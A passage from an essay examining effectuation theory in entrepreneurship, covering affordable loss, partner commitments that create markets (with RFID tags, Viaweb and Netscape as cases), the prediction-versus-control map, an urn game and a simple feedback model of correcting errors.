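Investors can also limit losses with a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to invest more later. Suppose a founder can run a trial for $20,000. The trial has a 30% chance of working, and if it does, she can spend another $80,000 to build a business worth $200,000. The trial is worth 0.3 × ($200,000 − $80,000) − $20,000, or $16,000, so she should run it.

A founder using affordable loss might risk the same $20,000 on the same trial, but she would ask only whether she could bear to lose the money and whether the trial was worth doing even if she lost it. The investor using real options still has to estimate the chance of success and the value of a business that does not exist yet. Dew and colleagues argue that this makes real options impractical for most founders. They also cite a criticism by the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that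 the method treats the opportunity as fixed, even though a founder's later work can change what the business is worth.

Estimating value has an advantage once the trial succeeds, because the investor can see that spending $80,000 on a business worth $200,000 makes sense. A founder with a strict $20,000 limit has already spent it and has to stop, unless she sets a new limit or finds someone else to pay.

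### Investing too little

Dew and colleagues expect founders who use the rule to almost always invest less than a surviving venture turns out to have needed. A founder who relies on forecasts may invest too much or too little. Investing little keeps losses small if the venture fails, so the founder may be less likely to go bankrupt. But it can also leave a good venture short of money and may make it more likely to fail, especially in a fast-growing market where a rival with more money can take most of the customers. Dew and colleagues suggest that promising ventures may therefore need investors who rely on forecasts.

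They also report evidence against what they predicted. In a study of angel investors (wealthy people who put their own money into young firms), those who emphasised control more than prediction had fewer failures and no fewer big successes. Affordable loss was only one part of these investors' approach, so the study can't isolate the rule's effect.

### Who bears the loss

A founder's limit covers only the founder's own losses. Dew and colleagues expect founders to risk more when they use credit cards or flexible loans from relatives, because the cost feels more distant. But relatives can lose their money too. Fred Smith started FedEx with his own $2 million inheritance and $2 million that belonged to his sister. A founder can also leave suppliers unpaid or employees without work. Sarasvathy estimates that about one firm in ten goes bankrupt owing money to creditors.

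In principle, everyone who joins the venture sets their own limit. This protects a partner who understands the risk, but not people who never agreed to take one. Even paying customers may not know what they are risking. The owners who bought Sarasvathy's pump controllers lost equipment that had worked before she arrived, and a cap on her own investment would not have prevented that loss.

### Predicting the worst case

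Dew and colleagues write that a founder can work out an affordable loss entirely from information about themselves. Founders do know their own savings, but they have to predict the worst case. The employee with $250,000 assumes that at worst she will lose the money and be back on the job market in two years. She is predicting that employers will still want her, that she will stay healthy and that nobody will sue her. If the venture is novel enough, the worst outcome may be one she hasn't thought of.

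Martina's interviews contain similar predictions. The founder of the payment system planned to fund it partly from what he expected to earn on other projects. The founder of the iPad game had no idea what an app should cost to develop, so he could limit his first payment but couldn't know whether it would pay for a finished game.

The second condition also involves a prediction, because a founder has to judge today whether the attempt will still seem worthwhile after the money is gone. These judgments are often easier than forecasting sales in a market that does not exist, because they require only an upper limit on the loss, not the odds of every outcome. A founder can make the limit more reliable by forming a limited company, refusing to guarantee its debts personally and buying insurance, though she still has to decide which disasters to insure against.

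## How do partners' commitments create a market?

A founder who limits her own stake usually needs other people to supply the rest of what the venture needs. *New market creation through transformation* (Sarasvathy and Dew, 2005) describes how a chain of commitments from these people could produce a new market. Sarasvathy and Dew based their model on Sarasvathy's recordings of expert founders and Dew's history of the industry that makes radio identification tags.

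A market can be described as a combination of demand, supply and institutions. Coca-Cola has a market because people will pay for the drink, companies can make it for what people will pay, and distributors and regulators help it reach drinkers safely. Someone who opens another branch of a coffee chain can rely on existing demand, supply and institutions from the first day. *Strategy and Entrepreneurship* (Sarasvathy and Venkataraman, 2000) contrasts this with cases in which neither supply nor demand obviously exists, so someone has to create one or both. One example is Netscape, which made an early web browser.

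### From one partner to a market

In outline, the process has five steps:

1. A founder takes stock of her means and asks what she could do with them.
2. She talks to people she knows or happens to meet, and asks them to commit something.
3. Someone does, and gains a say in what the product will be.
4. The new partner's money, skills and contacts let the venture do more, but the partner's wishes also rule out some versions of the product.
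5. Founder and partner approach other people together, and the cycle repeats.

Each partner's commitment adds to the venture's means but narrows its possible goals. A cook who teams up with a grocer might make dishes for the grocer's deli counter, while one who knows someone in the media might make cooking videos. Commitments that are hard to reverse, such as spending on research, narrow the goals more because later partners have to work around them. Eventually newcomers must take the product largely as it is or stay out. By then there is a recognisable market, and the firm needs causal reasoning to compete in it.

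Netscape began with a commitment between two people who had no product in mind. Early in 1994, a colleague showed the Mosaic web browser to Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics. Clark emailed Mosaic's main programmer, Marc Andreessen, whom he had never met, and later offered to fund whatever Andreessen thought of. They considered interactive television and an online gaming network before settling on a new browser, partly because Andreessen wanted to work with his old team again and feared that other firms would hire them first.

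### Why a commitment differs from a survey answer

Sarasvathy and Dew explain the third step with an imaginary sale. An entrepreneur offers a customer 1,000 green widgets at $100 each. He says he would buy them if they were blue, but changing the colour would cost $10,000. She could look for someone who wants green widgets, or pay for the change herself and hope he buys them. The effectual response is to ask him for the $10,000 up front and lower the price to $80 per widget. If he buys all 1,000, he spends $90,000 instead of $100,000. She earns $10,000 less than if she had paid for the change and sold at full price, but she doesn't lose the cost of the change if he decides not to buy.

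The customer might then ask for a share in the product instead of a discount. If the entrepreneur agrees, they become partners with a stake in blue widgets, and they can leave the details open until they have worked on the product together. They may end up with a colour that neither had thought of.

A customer who says "I would buy it in blue" in a survey commits no money and may be wrong about what he will do. If he pays $10,000, he becomes an actual customer and gives the entrepreneur the money to make the change. Sarasvathy and Dew (2005), in *Entrepreneurial logics for a technology of foolishness*, also contrast commitment with transaction. An ordinary sale can end when money and goods change hands, but a partner has a continuing say in the venture. Even so, one customer's commitment to blue widgets is weak evidence that anyone else will buy them.

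Partners select themselves in the sense that the founder does not rank candidates by how useful they might be. She negotiates with whoever is interested, and those who put something in become members. This screens out people who only sound keen, but it also loses some who would have bought the finished product and couldn't or wouldn't pay in advance. Sarasvathy and Dew accept that cost. They would sooner lose a real customer than let someone who will never buy shape the product. (They reverse their own statistical labels for the two errors at this point, but their meaning is clear.)

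### Refusals and surprises

Most people a founder approaches may refuse. Howard Schultz asked 242 people for money for the coffee-bar business that he later merged with Starbucks, and 217 turned him down, according to Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues in *Designing Organizations that Design Environments* (2008). In Sarasvathy and Dew's model, a refusal may mean that the product still needs changing or that the person has a better alternative. The partners can keep recruiting, look into the alternatives, or decide the product is finished and start competing. Refusals matter more as the product becomes fixed, because the partners can change less of it to win people over.

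Other surprises come from outside, such as a new regulation or a recession, or from an important partner leaving. These can destroy the whole network. But partners who still have some money and freedom to act can adapt the product to the surprise.

Sarasvathy and Dew use this thought experiment to show that a market could form this way. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees it will.

### The market for cheap radio tags

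A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with an antenna. A reader sends a radio signal that powers the chip, and the chip sends back its identity. In 1998 David Brock, a roboticist at MIT, suggested that robots could read tags on objects instead of recognising the objects by sight. His colleague Sanjay Sarma thought that a much simpler chip could cut the price of a tag from a dollar or more to about ten cents. They and their students put a reader in an old microwave oven, which identified a tagged ready meal, looked up the instructions online and cooked it.

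In *A History of the EPC*, Sarma (2005) writes that he had expected factories to be the first to use cheap tags. He changed his mind in early 1999 after meeting Kevin Ashton, a brand manager at Procter & Gamble, who wanted tags on everything in a shop because popular products were often missing from the shelves. Ashton introduced the researchers to senior managers at his own company and at Gillette. The researchers also met Alan Haberman, who had helped establish the barcode and was seeking a successor on behalf of the Uniform Code Council, which ran barcodes in the United States. They agreed to turn the project into a larger research centre, the Auto-ID Center.

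The main commitments were as follows.

| Date | Who committed | What they committed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–99 | MIT's mechanical engineering department | $100,000 |
| September 1999 | Uniform Code Council, Procter & Gamble and Gillette | Founding sponsorship; Procter & Gamble also paid Ashton's salary as the centre's director |
| From late 2000 | Alien Technology, a start-up | Work on a simple protocol (the rules by which tags and readers communicate) and production of the chips |
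| 2001 | Walmart | Sponsorship, and later the chair of a field trial with 40 companies |
| 2002 | Matrics, another start-up | Its own protocol, opened to others, and production of the chips |
| November 2002 | Gillette | An order for 500 million tags from Alien |
| 2003 | MIT | Free licences to a new non-profit body, EPCglobal |

Sarma (2012), in *How Inexpensive RFID Is Revolutionizing the Supply Chain*, recalls that the researchers pitched to more than 30 companies before signing the first three sponsors. Packaging World's *About the Auto-ID Center* says the Uniform Code Council took the lead and enlisted the two companies. Both accounts may be partly right, since Haberman and Ashton were looking for help before they met the researchers, and it is often hard to tell who selected whom.

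The partners brought new means and imposed limits. Sarma had wanted a single protocol for the whole world, but he accepted Matrics's protocol as a second standard because several sponsors liked its product and one reader could handle both. In 2001 a large retailer surprised the researchers by insisting on a way to switch tags off permanently, and this became part of the design. The researchers could point to this feature when the press later warned that strangers could scan people's shopping, although Sarma thinks the controversy still put off undecided companies.

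By the time MIT wound the centre down in 2003, sponsors had put in about $20 million, according to Information Age's *MIT to wind down RFID research centre*. But some of the later growth came from pressure by Walmart, which announced in 2003 that its top 100 suppliers would have to tag certain goods from 2005. Suppliers complained that they paid for the tags while retailers got the benefits. A mathematical model in *Timing of RFID Adoption in a Supply Chain* suggests that relying on volunteers would have been slow, because two firms in a supply chain tend to adopt tags too late when each can benefit from the other's spending. The delay is often shorter if they split the cost equally.

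RFID adoption was slower than enthusiasts had hoped, and the 2008 financial crash put several RFID start-ups out of business. But retailers also learned from the crash how costly it was to hold stock they could not sell, and clothing shops, which struggle to keep track of sizes, became the leading users. Sarma expected the industry to make about 2.5 billion tags in 2012.

Partners clearly helped to decide what the tags were for, how they worked and who ran the system. But the founders also relied on forecasts. They had a fixed aim of putting cheap tags everywhere, and they bet that simple chips would lead to large orders, which would bring the price down. Dew's history of the same industry helped to produce the model, so the case illustrates the model but can't independently confirm it.

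### Viaweb

Viaweb, which made software for building online shops, is a harder case for the theory. Sarasvathy bases her account on an interview with its co-founder Paul Graham. He and his partners first tried to put art galleries online, but galleries didn't want this. Similar software could generate online shops, and the press was talking about e-commerce a lot, so they switched. But most merchants didn't want to sell online yet either, and the founders, who were frightened of customers, kept writing code.

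Sarasvathy focuses on the people who joined the founders. A friend put in $10,000. When one of them, Robert Morris, grew reluctant to keep programming alone, the founders persuaded his classmate Trevor to help. Investors who knew them supplied just enough money to continue. Later Morris took a summer job elsewhere, and the investors pressed for an outside businessman to take charge. Near the end of that summer, as Graham put it, "we found Fred Egan—or rather, he found us". Graham credits Egan with saving the company, and Sarasvathy treats Egan as a partner who selected himself.

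Sarasvathy's account helps explain how Viaweb survived, but not where the demand for its product came from. The widget customer changed what the seller offered by asking for blue, but none of the partners she describes changed what Viaweb sold. Graham says that when merchants started to want online shops, "we were there". The founders had relied on a forecast they picked up from the press, and they kept going until it came true. Sarasvathy concedes that this part of the story does not sound like effectuation, although she sees a little of it in their reuse of the gallery software.

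Egan's arrival is weak evidence too. The founders were already looking for a chief executive, and Graham himself calls finding him luck. If every helpful newcomer counts as a self-selected partner, almost any company that survives will seem to support the theory. A fair test would also count the newcomers who did damage and the companies that nobody came to help.

Persisting with a product that buyers don't yet want is closer to visionary strategy, in which a founder tries to win others over to a fixed picture of the future. The two approaches differ most when a potential partner asks for a change. A visionary looks for someone else who will accept the picture as it is, while an effectual founder is willing to change it in return for a real commitment. Many founders do some of each. Schultz added chairs and varied the music when his first customers didn't like standing or listening to opera,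 but he refused to sell artificially flavoured coffee, despite growing demand, because he thought it would damage the brand.

Effectuation also overlaps with bricolage, making do with whatever is at hand. Graham's team did this when it turned gallery software into shop software. Both start from available means and need little forecasting, but a person can practise bricolage alone and with a fixed goal. Sarasvathy associates bricolage with adapting to circumstances. In effectuation, founders also try to change their circumstances, mainly by gaining partners whose commitments alter the venture's purpose.

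### Is effectuation a random walk?

If any new partner can redirect a venture, its course may depend on little more than chance. Critics have compared effectuation to a random walk, in which each step goes in a direction unrelated to the one before. Someone who takes 100 equal steps this way typically ends up only about ten steps from where they started. A founder who changes her product for each new partner might likewise work for years and make little progress.

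Silberzahn and Vian (2026), in *How is effectuation effectual?*, reply that the venture connects one step to the next. They describe it as an artifact, something that people design and redesign, and draw on Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part depends heavily on its own components and only slightly on other parts, so people can change one part without upsetting the rest. In Silberzahn and Vian's account, the principles of effectuation guide founders as they create, protect, join and recombine these parts. In her 2003 essay, Sarasvathy had already called near-decomposability an essential feature of enduring designs, but Silberzahn and Vian use it to explain how founders can act without predictions and without acting at random.

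The radio tags show how this can work. Each tag carried little more than a number, and the product information sat on a network, so companies could add to it without redesigning the chip. The centre also commissioned a reader that could handle different protocols. The second generation of tags changed the protocol but kept much of the system around it. When Sarma started work on that generation, he and a colleague could assure users that one reader would read both old and new tags.

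Near-decomposability therefore helps to explain why a venture is stable, but it explains much less about the venture's direction. Each step of a random walk also begins where the last one ended, so continuity alone doesn't answer the objection. Separable parts make good and bad changes alike easier, so founders still need a reason to alter one part and protect another.

Partners give a venture part of its direction. They pay only for changes they want, and each commitment rules out some later ones, so a venture that keeps attracting partners tends to settle into a definite form, unlike a random walk. The founders' own broad aims, such as Sarma's cheap tags or Schultz's authentic coffee, also give it direction. But a venture can settle on a poor product as easily as a good one. The experts in Sarasvathy's study took the same computer game into 18 industries, and the process itself doesn't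 show which of them was worth entering.

### Partners who take advantage

Sarasvathy and Dew argue that opportunists, people who use deceit to get what they want, have little reason to join a venture early. They would have to commit something before anyone knew what the market was worth, and they could make money more reliably elsewhere. Sarasvathy and Augier likewise propose in *Integrating Cognition, Evolution, and Design* (2004) that theorists should start from docility instead of opportunism. Docility is Simon's term for people's readiness to learn from others and be persuaded by them.

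But Sarasvathy and Dew go too far when they say effectual networks make opportunism irrelevant to creating new markets. The widget customer pays before he knows whether the entrepreneur can make a blue widget, and their agreement is deliberately vague, so he can enforce little of it. The customer might also take the finished design to a cheaper supplier. Partners can do harm without deceiving anyone, as when Morris's summer job hurt Viaweb.

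Sarasvathy and Dew expect some partners to turn opportunistic once the market becomes more predictable. Something like this happened with the radio tags. The Auto-ID Center had adopted some rules on intellectual property in 2001, but as commercial sales approached, companies with patents began manoeuvring to protect them, since even a fraction of a cent per tag could be worth a lot. EPCglobal had to deal with these claims before the new protocol could become a standard free of outside patents. Early commitments may bring in cooperative partners, but founders also need clear agreements about ownership before the market becomes valuable.

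### The wrong first partners

The effectual founder makes a deal with the first partner who will commit, without searching for a better one. This saves time but can be expensive. Suppose she sells 1,000 blue widgets for $80 each when another buyer would have paid $120 each for 1,000 green ones. She gives up $40,000 in revenue. Sarasvathy and Dew reply that she can't calculate the value of a buyer who may not exist, and that she and her partner can renegotiate if one appears. They accept that she should not ignore a buyer she is reasonably sure about.

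They nevertheless claim that a partner in hand is always worth more than imagined ones. That doesn't follow, because imagined partners may be worth a lot even if nobody can calculate how much. A few phone calls before signing might take very little effort. Renegotiating also gets harder over time, since the first partner may own a share of the product and the firm may have spent money on a design that only this partner wants.

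The first sponsors of the radio tags may have steered them towards a difficult market. Procter & Gamble and Gillette sold everyday goods through large retailers, and Sarma later judged retail the most challenging industry to start with. Thousands of shops had to install readers and retrain staff, which was a huge task. Clothing retailers eventually had a more pressing need and could use the same basic technology, so the early choice delayed the market but didn't prevent it from developing. A product whose parts were harder to separate might not have recovered.

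### Founders with few contacts

A process that begins with the people a founder knows will favour founders who know useful people. Sarma worked at MIT and relied on Ashton's introductions, and Graham had a friend who could spare $10,000. Sarasvathy and Dew point out that networks can also start by chance. The potter Josiah Wedgwood was laid up in Liverpool with an injured knee when his doctor introduced him to Thomas Bentley, who became his business partner. Andreessen and Clark were strangers too, but Clark emailed Andreessen because he had seen the browser, and someone with no such work to show is less likely to be contacted that way.

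Contacts matter even more when most people refuse. At most 25 of the 242 people Schultz approached invested, or about one in ten. If each person decided independently, a founder with the same odds who could approach only ten people would have about a one in three chance that all ten would refuse. A less well-connected founder may also face worse odds with each person. She can improve her chances by making something that strangers can see and by asking for smaller commitments at first, though both take time, which she may not have.

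## Can anyone control a future they cannot predict?

Founders who gather commitments can influence a market before anyone can forecast its size. Sarasvathy generalizes this observation in two maxims. People who reason causally assume that they can control the future to the extent that they can predict it, while people who reason effectually assume that they can do without predictions to the extent that they can act through what they already control.

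*What is Effectuation?*, an introduction on the theory's own website, leaves out the words "to the extent" and gives the effectual maxim as "If I can control the future, I do not need to predict it." That version is close to a truism, because someone with full control of the future would already know what was coming. Including "to the extent" makes the claim stronger, since it implies that even partial control reduces the need for forecasts. Sarasvathy goes further, writing that when people use control as their strategy, prediction is "unnecessary and irrelevant".

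Her everyday example is an umbrella. A person can check the forecast and decide whether to take one, or can always carry it and ignore the forecast. Someone who always carries it doesn't need a forecast but could still benefit from one. Suppose it rains one day in five, the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella costs $1 a day, and a soaking costs $10. Someone who never carries it loses $2 a day on average, and someone who always does loses $1. Someone with perfect forecasts carries it only on wet days and loses an average of 20 cents a day, so the forecasts are worth 80 cents a day to a person who would otherwise always carry it.

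The umbrella protects its owner from the rain but doesn't stop it, much as a limit on losses protects a founder whose venture fails. Persuading a customer to place an order is a different kind of control, because it changes what happens. Sarasvathy's claim covers both kinds, but the second is harder to achieve and matters more for creating a market.

### A map of prediction and control

In *What to do next*, Wiltbank, Dew and colleagues (2006) argued that prediction and control are independent, so a firm can pursue control while predicting very little. They observed that most advice to firms in uncertain situations recommended either planning or adapting, and that the two differed mainly in how much they relied on prediction. The emphasis on prediction rested on an assumption that a firm can control whatever it can predict.

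If prediction and control are separate, a strategy can be high or low on each, which gives four types. The original names were planning, adaptive, visionary and transformative. Sarasvathy now calls planning "causal" and transformative "effectual", and calls the whole map CAVE, after the initials of the current names.

Imagine a local radio station that is losing listeners and has to decide what to do next.

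| Original name | CAVE name | Prediction | Control | What the station might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Causal | High | Low | Forecast which kind of programme will have the largest audience in five years, and switch to it |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | Low | Low | Try several programmes, check the audience every month and drop the weak ones |
| Visionary | Visionary | High | High | Decide that the town will come to love live jazz, and broadcast it until the town does |
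| Transformative | Effectual | Low | High | Ask a college, a hospital and local shops what they would pay to put on air, and rebuild the station around those that sign up |

The planner and the adapter both take the town's tastes as given. *Prediction and control* (Mauer, Wuebker and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual advice to entrepreneurs as a choice between these two approaches, learning to plan better or learning to react faster, in surroundings that nobody can change. The visionary and the effectual manager both try to change the surroundings, but only the visionary starts out knowing what the station should become.

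Sarasvathy also uses the map to sort tools. She places business plans in the causal quarter, along with lean startup, in which founders test their guesses about customers with quick experiments. She classes the investor pitch as visionary, and resilience and resourcefulness as adaptive. A founder can move between quarters over time. In her reading, Paul Graham started Viaweb's predecessor as a visionary, fell back on trial and error when art galleries turned it down, and learned to value control only after years of trouble with investors and colleagues.

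Sarasvathy writes that a person's position on the map depends on how predictable and controllable the future seems to them beforehand, not on how it turns out. So the radio manager who thinks she can win over the college and the hospital is effectual even if both refuse to see her. The map is useful for describing how people think, but it can't show that control works, because founders who have real influence and founders who only imagine they have it belong in the same place.

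According to Sarasvathy, expert entrepreneurs treat the future as unpredictable when in doubt, much as a court presumes innocence. They have decided in advance that they would rather wrongly distrust a forecast than wrongly trust one. One of them argued that a founder will soon discover the first mistake but is likely to suffer badly from the second. He added that predictable markets attract smarter people with more money, and he would rather not compete with them.

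This policy is sensible for someone who can change course easily, but less so for someone with one chance to buy a site or a patent, who may learn that the forecast was right only after another buyer has acted on it. A founder who overestimates her influence may also keep spending on customers she could never have persuaded.

*Effectuation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Welter and Kim, 2017) compares effectuation with causal reasoning in a computer simulation. Effectuation did better until the simulated entrepreneur could predict the future correctly more than 75% of the time. This held under risk as well as uncertainty, so Welter and Kim suggest that effectuation is useful wherever prediction is difficult, not only under Knightian uncertainty. The exact threshold means little outside the simulation, since it must depend on how much the simulated founders can change and how much a wrong forecast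 harms them. Mauer and colleagues also simulated the two approaches, varying how unpredictable the environment was, how unclear the goals were and how hard it was to tell which information mattered. They concluded that the approach has to suit both the idea and its setting.

### Adding balls to the urn

Sarasvathy's urns illustrate how control can replace a forecast. Suppose a player wins $100 by drawing a red ball from an urn that holds 10 red balls and 10 green ones. She wins half the time. If she first adds 80 red balls, 90 of the 100 balls are red and she wins 90% of the time.

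She doesn't need to know the original mix. If she knows only that the urn holds 20 balls, adding 80 red ones gives her at least an 80% chance of winning, even if all 20 were green. A causal player would draw samples to estimate the mix and then decide whether to bet. The effectual player barely needs that estimate, because adding red balls improves her chance of winning more than any estimate could.

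But she does need to know which colour wins. If the prize is for green, adding 80 red balls cuts her chance from 50% to 10%. She also needs a supply of red balls and a rough idea of how many balls are already in the urn. In an urn with 10,000 balls of each colour, 80 more red ones raise her chance to only 50.2%. A founder may have similarly little influence over the habits of a whole country, but may have more over those of a single office building.

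Finally, she needs to have no equally strong opponent. If a rival who wins on green adds 80 green balls, the urn holds 90 of each colour and her chance is back to 50%. Whether she should have added her 80 red balls depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. Suppose they cost her $30. If the rival was going to add green balls anyway, buying the red ones was right, because she can expect $20 after paying for them, compared with $10 if she had done nothing. If the rival added green balls only in response to hers, buying them reduced what she can expect from $50 to $20. She could use the affordable-loss rule to judge whether she could spare the $30, but she would have to predict the rival's behaviour to know whether spending it was wise.

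If a partner adds 40 of the 80 red balls in return for half the prize, each person spends $15 for an expected $45. A deal with the rival would be better still, since neither side would have to buy any balls. Sarasvathy's emphasis on gathering partners makes sense here, because the founder no longer has to guess the moves of any possible opponent who joins the venture.

Adding the balls also makes the draw easier to predict. At the start nobody could say which colour was more likely, but afterwards red is a safe bet. Sarasvathy calls this effect paradoxical. People who treat the future as unpredictable and set out to shape it can end up making it predictable, while making the present less predictable. In the ball game, the other players did not foresee that someone would add 80 red balls.

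In *Prediction- and Control-Based Strategies in Entrepreneurship*, Kuechle, Boulu-Reshef and Carr (2016) tested how prediction and control affect people's willingness to bet. They offered people bets with unknown odds and compared those who estimated the odds by sampling with those who acted to shape them. People who had used control were more likely than the samplers to accept the bet after a favourable result and less likely to accept it after an unfavourable one. Trying to shape an outcome seems to make people respond more strongly to early results. That may help a founder quit a hopeless venture sooner, but it may also lead her to read too much into one early sale.

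### Correcting errors without forecasting them

The urn game ends after one draw, but a business continues, and its owner can correct her course as she goes. A thermostat does something similar. It keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by turning on the heating whenever the temperature falls. This is feedback, and a standard model from control engineering shows how much it can achieve:

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

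Let x(t) be the gap in week t between the number of lunches people order from a cook and the number she wants to sell. If x is −8, she is eight orders short. Her action, u(t), might be how much she spends on promotion, with negative values meaning she cuts back. The number b is how many orders one unit of promotion brings in. The last term, w(t), is a shock she can't foresee, such as a flu outbreak or a new office opening nearby. The shocks average zero, are independent of one another, and have standard deviation s, roughly the size of a typical shock. The gap starts at zero.

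If the cook does nothing, the shocks accumulate. The variances of independent shocks add, so after 100 weeks the standard deviation of the gap is √100 × s, or 10s. If a typical shock is five orders, she will typically be about 50 orders above or below her target.

Now suppose that b is 1 and she always sets u = −x, so that when she is eight orders short she adds eight units of promotion. The old gap cancels out:

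x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t) + w(t) = w(t)

Only the latest shock remains, so the spread stays at s, or five orders, for as long as she keeps this up, even though she has not forecast any of the shocks.

A forecaster who never corrects past errors would do worse than the cook, even with excellent forecasts. Suppose he foresees enough of each shock to remove 90% of its variance by adjusting his promotion in advance. The remaining 10% still accumulates, and after 100 weeks his spread is √10 × s, or about 3.2s. The cook, who forecasts nothing, has less than a third of that. This supports Sarasvathy, because it shows that correcting errors can be worth more than foreseeing them when people can act often and see the results quickly. Doing both is best, since a cook who could also forecast part of each shock would reduce the spread below s.

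The result depends on b, however. Suppose b is −1, so that promotion drives customers away, perhaps because they valued the lunches for being exclusive. The cook doesn't know this and follows the same rule:

x(t+1) = x(t) + x(t) + w(t) = 2x(t) + w(t)

The existing gap doubles each week, so a shortfall of one order grows to more than 1,000 in ten weeks, even without further shocks. The harder she tries to correct it, the worse it gets. Sarasvathy's own lunch service had a similar problem, because hiring someone to make the deliveries drove away customers who had enjoyed talking with her. Hiring more delivery staff to win them back would have made matters worse.

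The cook doesn't have to know b exactly, but she does need to know which way her action works and roughly how strongly. When she sets u = −x, a fraction 1 − b of the old gap remains after a week, so the gap shrinks whenever b is between 0 and 2. If b is 0.5, half the gap remains each week and the spread settles at about 1.15s, which is hardly worse than before. If b is 3, she overcorrects, and the gap doubles and changes direction every week.

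The model therefore distinguishes two kinds of prediction, forecasting events, such as the flu outbreak or the new office, and knowing the effects of one's own actions, such as what promotion does to orders. Feedback can replace much of the forecasting, but it depends on knowing the effects of one's actions. Computer scientists have proved theorems about when an AI agent must have this knowledge of effects, which they call a world model.

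Wiltbank and colleagues are right that the ability to forecast events and the ability to influence them can vary independently. The cook may have strong influence over her orders and no idea what next week will bring, while an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second and cannot change it. But their framework does not separately account for whether people know what effects their actions will have. Someone who has the power to change a situation without knowing which way her actions will change it does not control it.

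### Can founders do without knowing the effects?

Sarasvathy accepts that knowledge about the past and present is valid and useful, including scientific knowledge established through successful predictions. But she thinks that predictions about what people can do with this knowledge are often useless, and that it is even harder to predict how other people will react to what we do. The cook's b is a prediction about how other people will react. If Sarasvathy is right that founders can't make such predictions, then they can't tell whether their efforts help, which is a bigger problem than her theory suggests.

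Sarasvathy's examples imply that founders often do know what effect their actions will have. She quotes Graham's conclusion that investors "like to be bossed around, like horses", and that it reassures them when the founder is in control. She presents this as a lesson about control without prediction, but Graham is predicting how investors will respond to firmness. If he is wrong and firmness offends them, taking charge will lose him the money.

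Her discussion of COVID-19 has the same problem. She writes that scientists developed the vaccines through predictive methods, but that getting people to take them required persuasion, regulation, improvised local arrangements and bargaining over incentives, which she classes as non-predictive control. But an official who offers people a payment to get vaccinated must expect it to persuade more people than it makes suspicious, even though the official can't forecast what each person will do.

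Sarasvathy anticipates the objection that using a tool always means predicting its effect. People asked what they could do with an umbrella suggest using it as a walking stick, a basket, a weapon or a work of art, as well as to keep dry. A founder might think of insurance, because an umbrella is an insurer's trademark. She argues that having something within one's control can therefore prompt many different actions without any prediction of where they will lead. This is a good account of how people come up with ideas, but someone who leans on the umbrella is relying on it being strong enough to hold her. The variety of uses gives her more effects to choose from, but she still has to know something about the one she chooses.

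A better defence is that founders can learn the effects of their actions by trying them. Suppose the cook doesn't know whether promotion attracts or repels customers, and runs one week of promotion large enough to change orders by as much as a typical shock. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the result will point in the wrong direction about 16% of the time. If she averages four such trials, the chance of being misled falls to about 2%. Small, affordable steps are well suited to such trials. But the trials help by teaching her to predict the effect of her action, and they work only if that effect stays the same long enough to measure, which it wouldn't if customers liked the first promotion but were annoyed by the fourth.

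### When correction comes too late

Feedback also requires prompt results. Suppose b is 1 again but the cook sees each week's figures a week late, so she corrects last week's gap instead of the current one. She keeps promoting after the shortfall has gone, overshoots, and then cuts back for too long. After 100 weeks the spread is about 8.2s, little better than the 10s she would have had by doing nothing. If she corrects only half of last week's gap each time, the spread settles at about 1.5s. Founders often wait months to learn whether a change has worked, which is a reason to make only small changes in response to the latest news, especially if it is old.

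Some decisions can't be corrected. *How is strategy useful in a world of knightian uncertainty (2024)* calls a decision "non-divisible" if there is only one trial, and "crucial" if making it changes the conditions in which it was made. Experiments can't resolve the uncertainty in such cases. The paper's running example is Thomas Edison's introduction of the first electric lighting system. A company can bring electric light to the public for the first time only once, however many times it has tested the bulb. Doing so also changes the market, because the company then faces new competitors and customers who have seen the result.

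Commitments help somewhat with decisions like this. A company that has signed up customers and suppliers before it builds has replaced some of its guesses with contracts, and its partners share the loss if the project fails. But the company still has to take one large step that it can't take back and try again, so it has to rely on what it believes about the consequences.

### Is effectuation a form of judgment?

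Other scholars think that effectual founders rely on prediction throughout but call it something else. They follow Frank Knight and the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises in treating judgment as central to entrepreneurship. By judgment they mean deciding how to use resources when the future is uncertain and no formula gives the answer. Sarasvathy and Dew rejected this view in 2013, arguing that entrepreneurship can proceed "without judgment".

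Rapp, Olbrich and Packard (2025), in *A logic of entrepreneurial action without judgment*, reply that the rejection of judgment rests on a bad definition. Sarasvathy and Dew had treated judgment as the ability to make decisions that turn out to be reasonable or successful. This is circular, since nobody could tell whether a founder had exercised judgment until the venture had succeeded or failed. Rapp and colleagues agree that the definition is useless, but point out that leading judgment theorists don't use it.

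They then look for where the principles of effectuation require judgment. A founder taking stock of her means has to decide whether a skill she hasn't used for years still counts, and whether an old acquaintance would really help. She may be overconfident about both. A founder who sets an affordable loss of $20,000 may soon find that a parent needs expensive medical treatment, a hailstorm has damaged her house or a better venture has appeared. Any of these could show that she couldn't afford the loss after all. When someone offers to join, she has to judge whether that person would help or harm the venture. And after a surprise such as a change of government, she can't know until later whether it was an opportunity.

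Rapp and colleagues conclude that an effectual founder continually makes small, cautious predictions, while a causal planner makes fewer, bolder ones. They see effectuation as one way of exercising judgment and think calling it "nonpredictive" is misleading.

Part of this argument relies on a very broad definition of judgment. Rapp and colleagues hold that every intentional action results from judgment, even resting or putting off a decision. By that definition, effectual founders use judgment, but so does everyone who acts intentionally, so we learn nothing particular about effectuation. Two other judgment theorists, Nicolai Foss and Peter Klein, had earlier called the disagreement largely semantic, and they are right about this part of it.

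Rapp and colleagues' reading of Milton Hershey's career has a related weakness. Hershey failed with candy businesses in Philadelphia and New York, then started a successful caramel company after an aunt provided security for a loan and a British buyer placed a large order. Sarasvathy and Dew tell the story to illustrate the importance of people who commit to a venture. Rapp and colleagues admit they can't know what Hershey was thinking, but they infer that he must have judged another candy company his best option because he tried again. They could have drawn a similar inference whatever he had done, so the case doesn't test their view.

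A narrower version of the argument is much stronger. Rapp and colleagues distinguish several kinds of judgment, including judgments about goals and about how to compare options. The most important here is "causality judgment", which covers what actions a person could take and what effects those actions might have. The feedback model requires the same knowledge.

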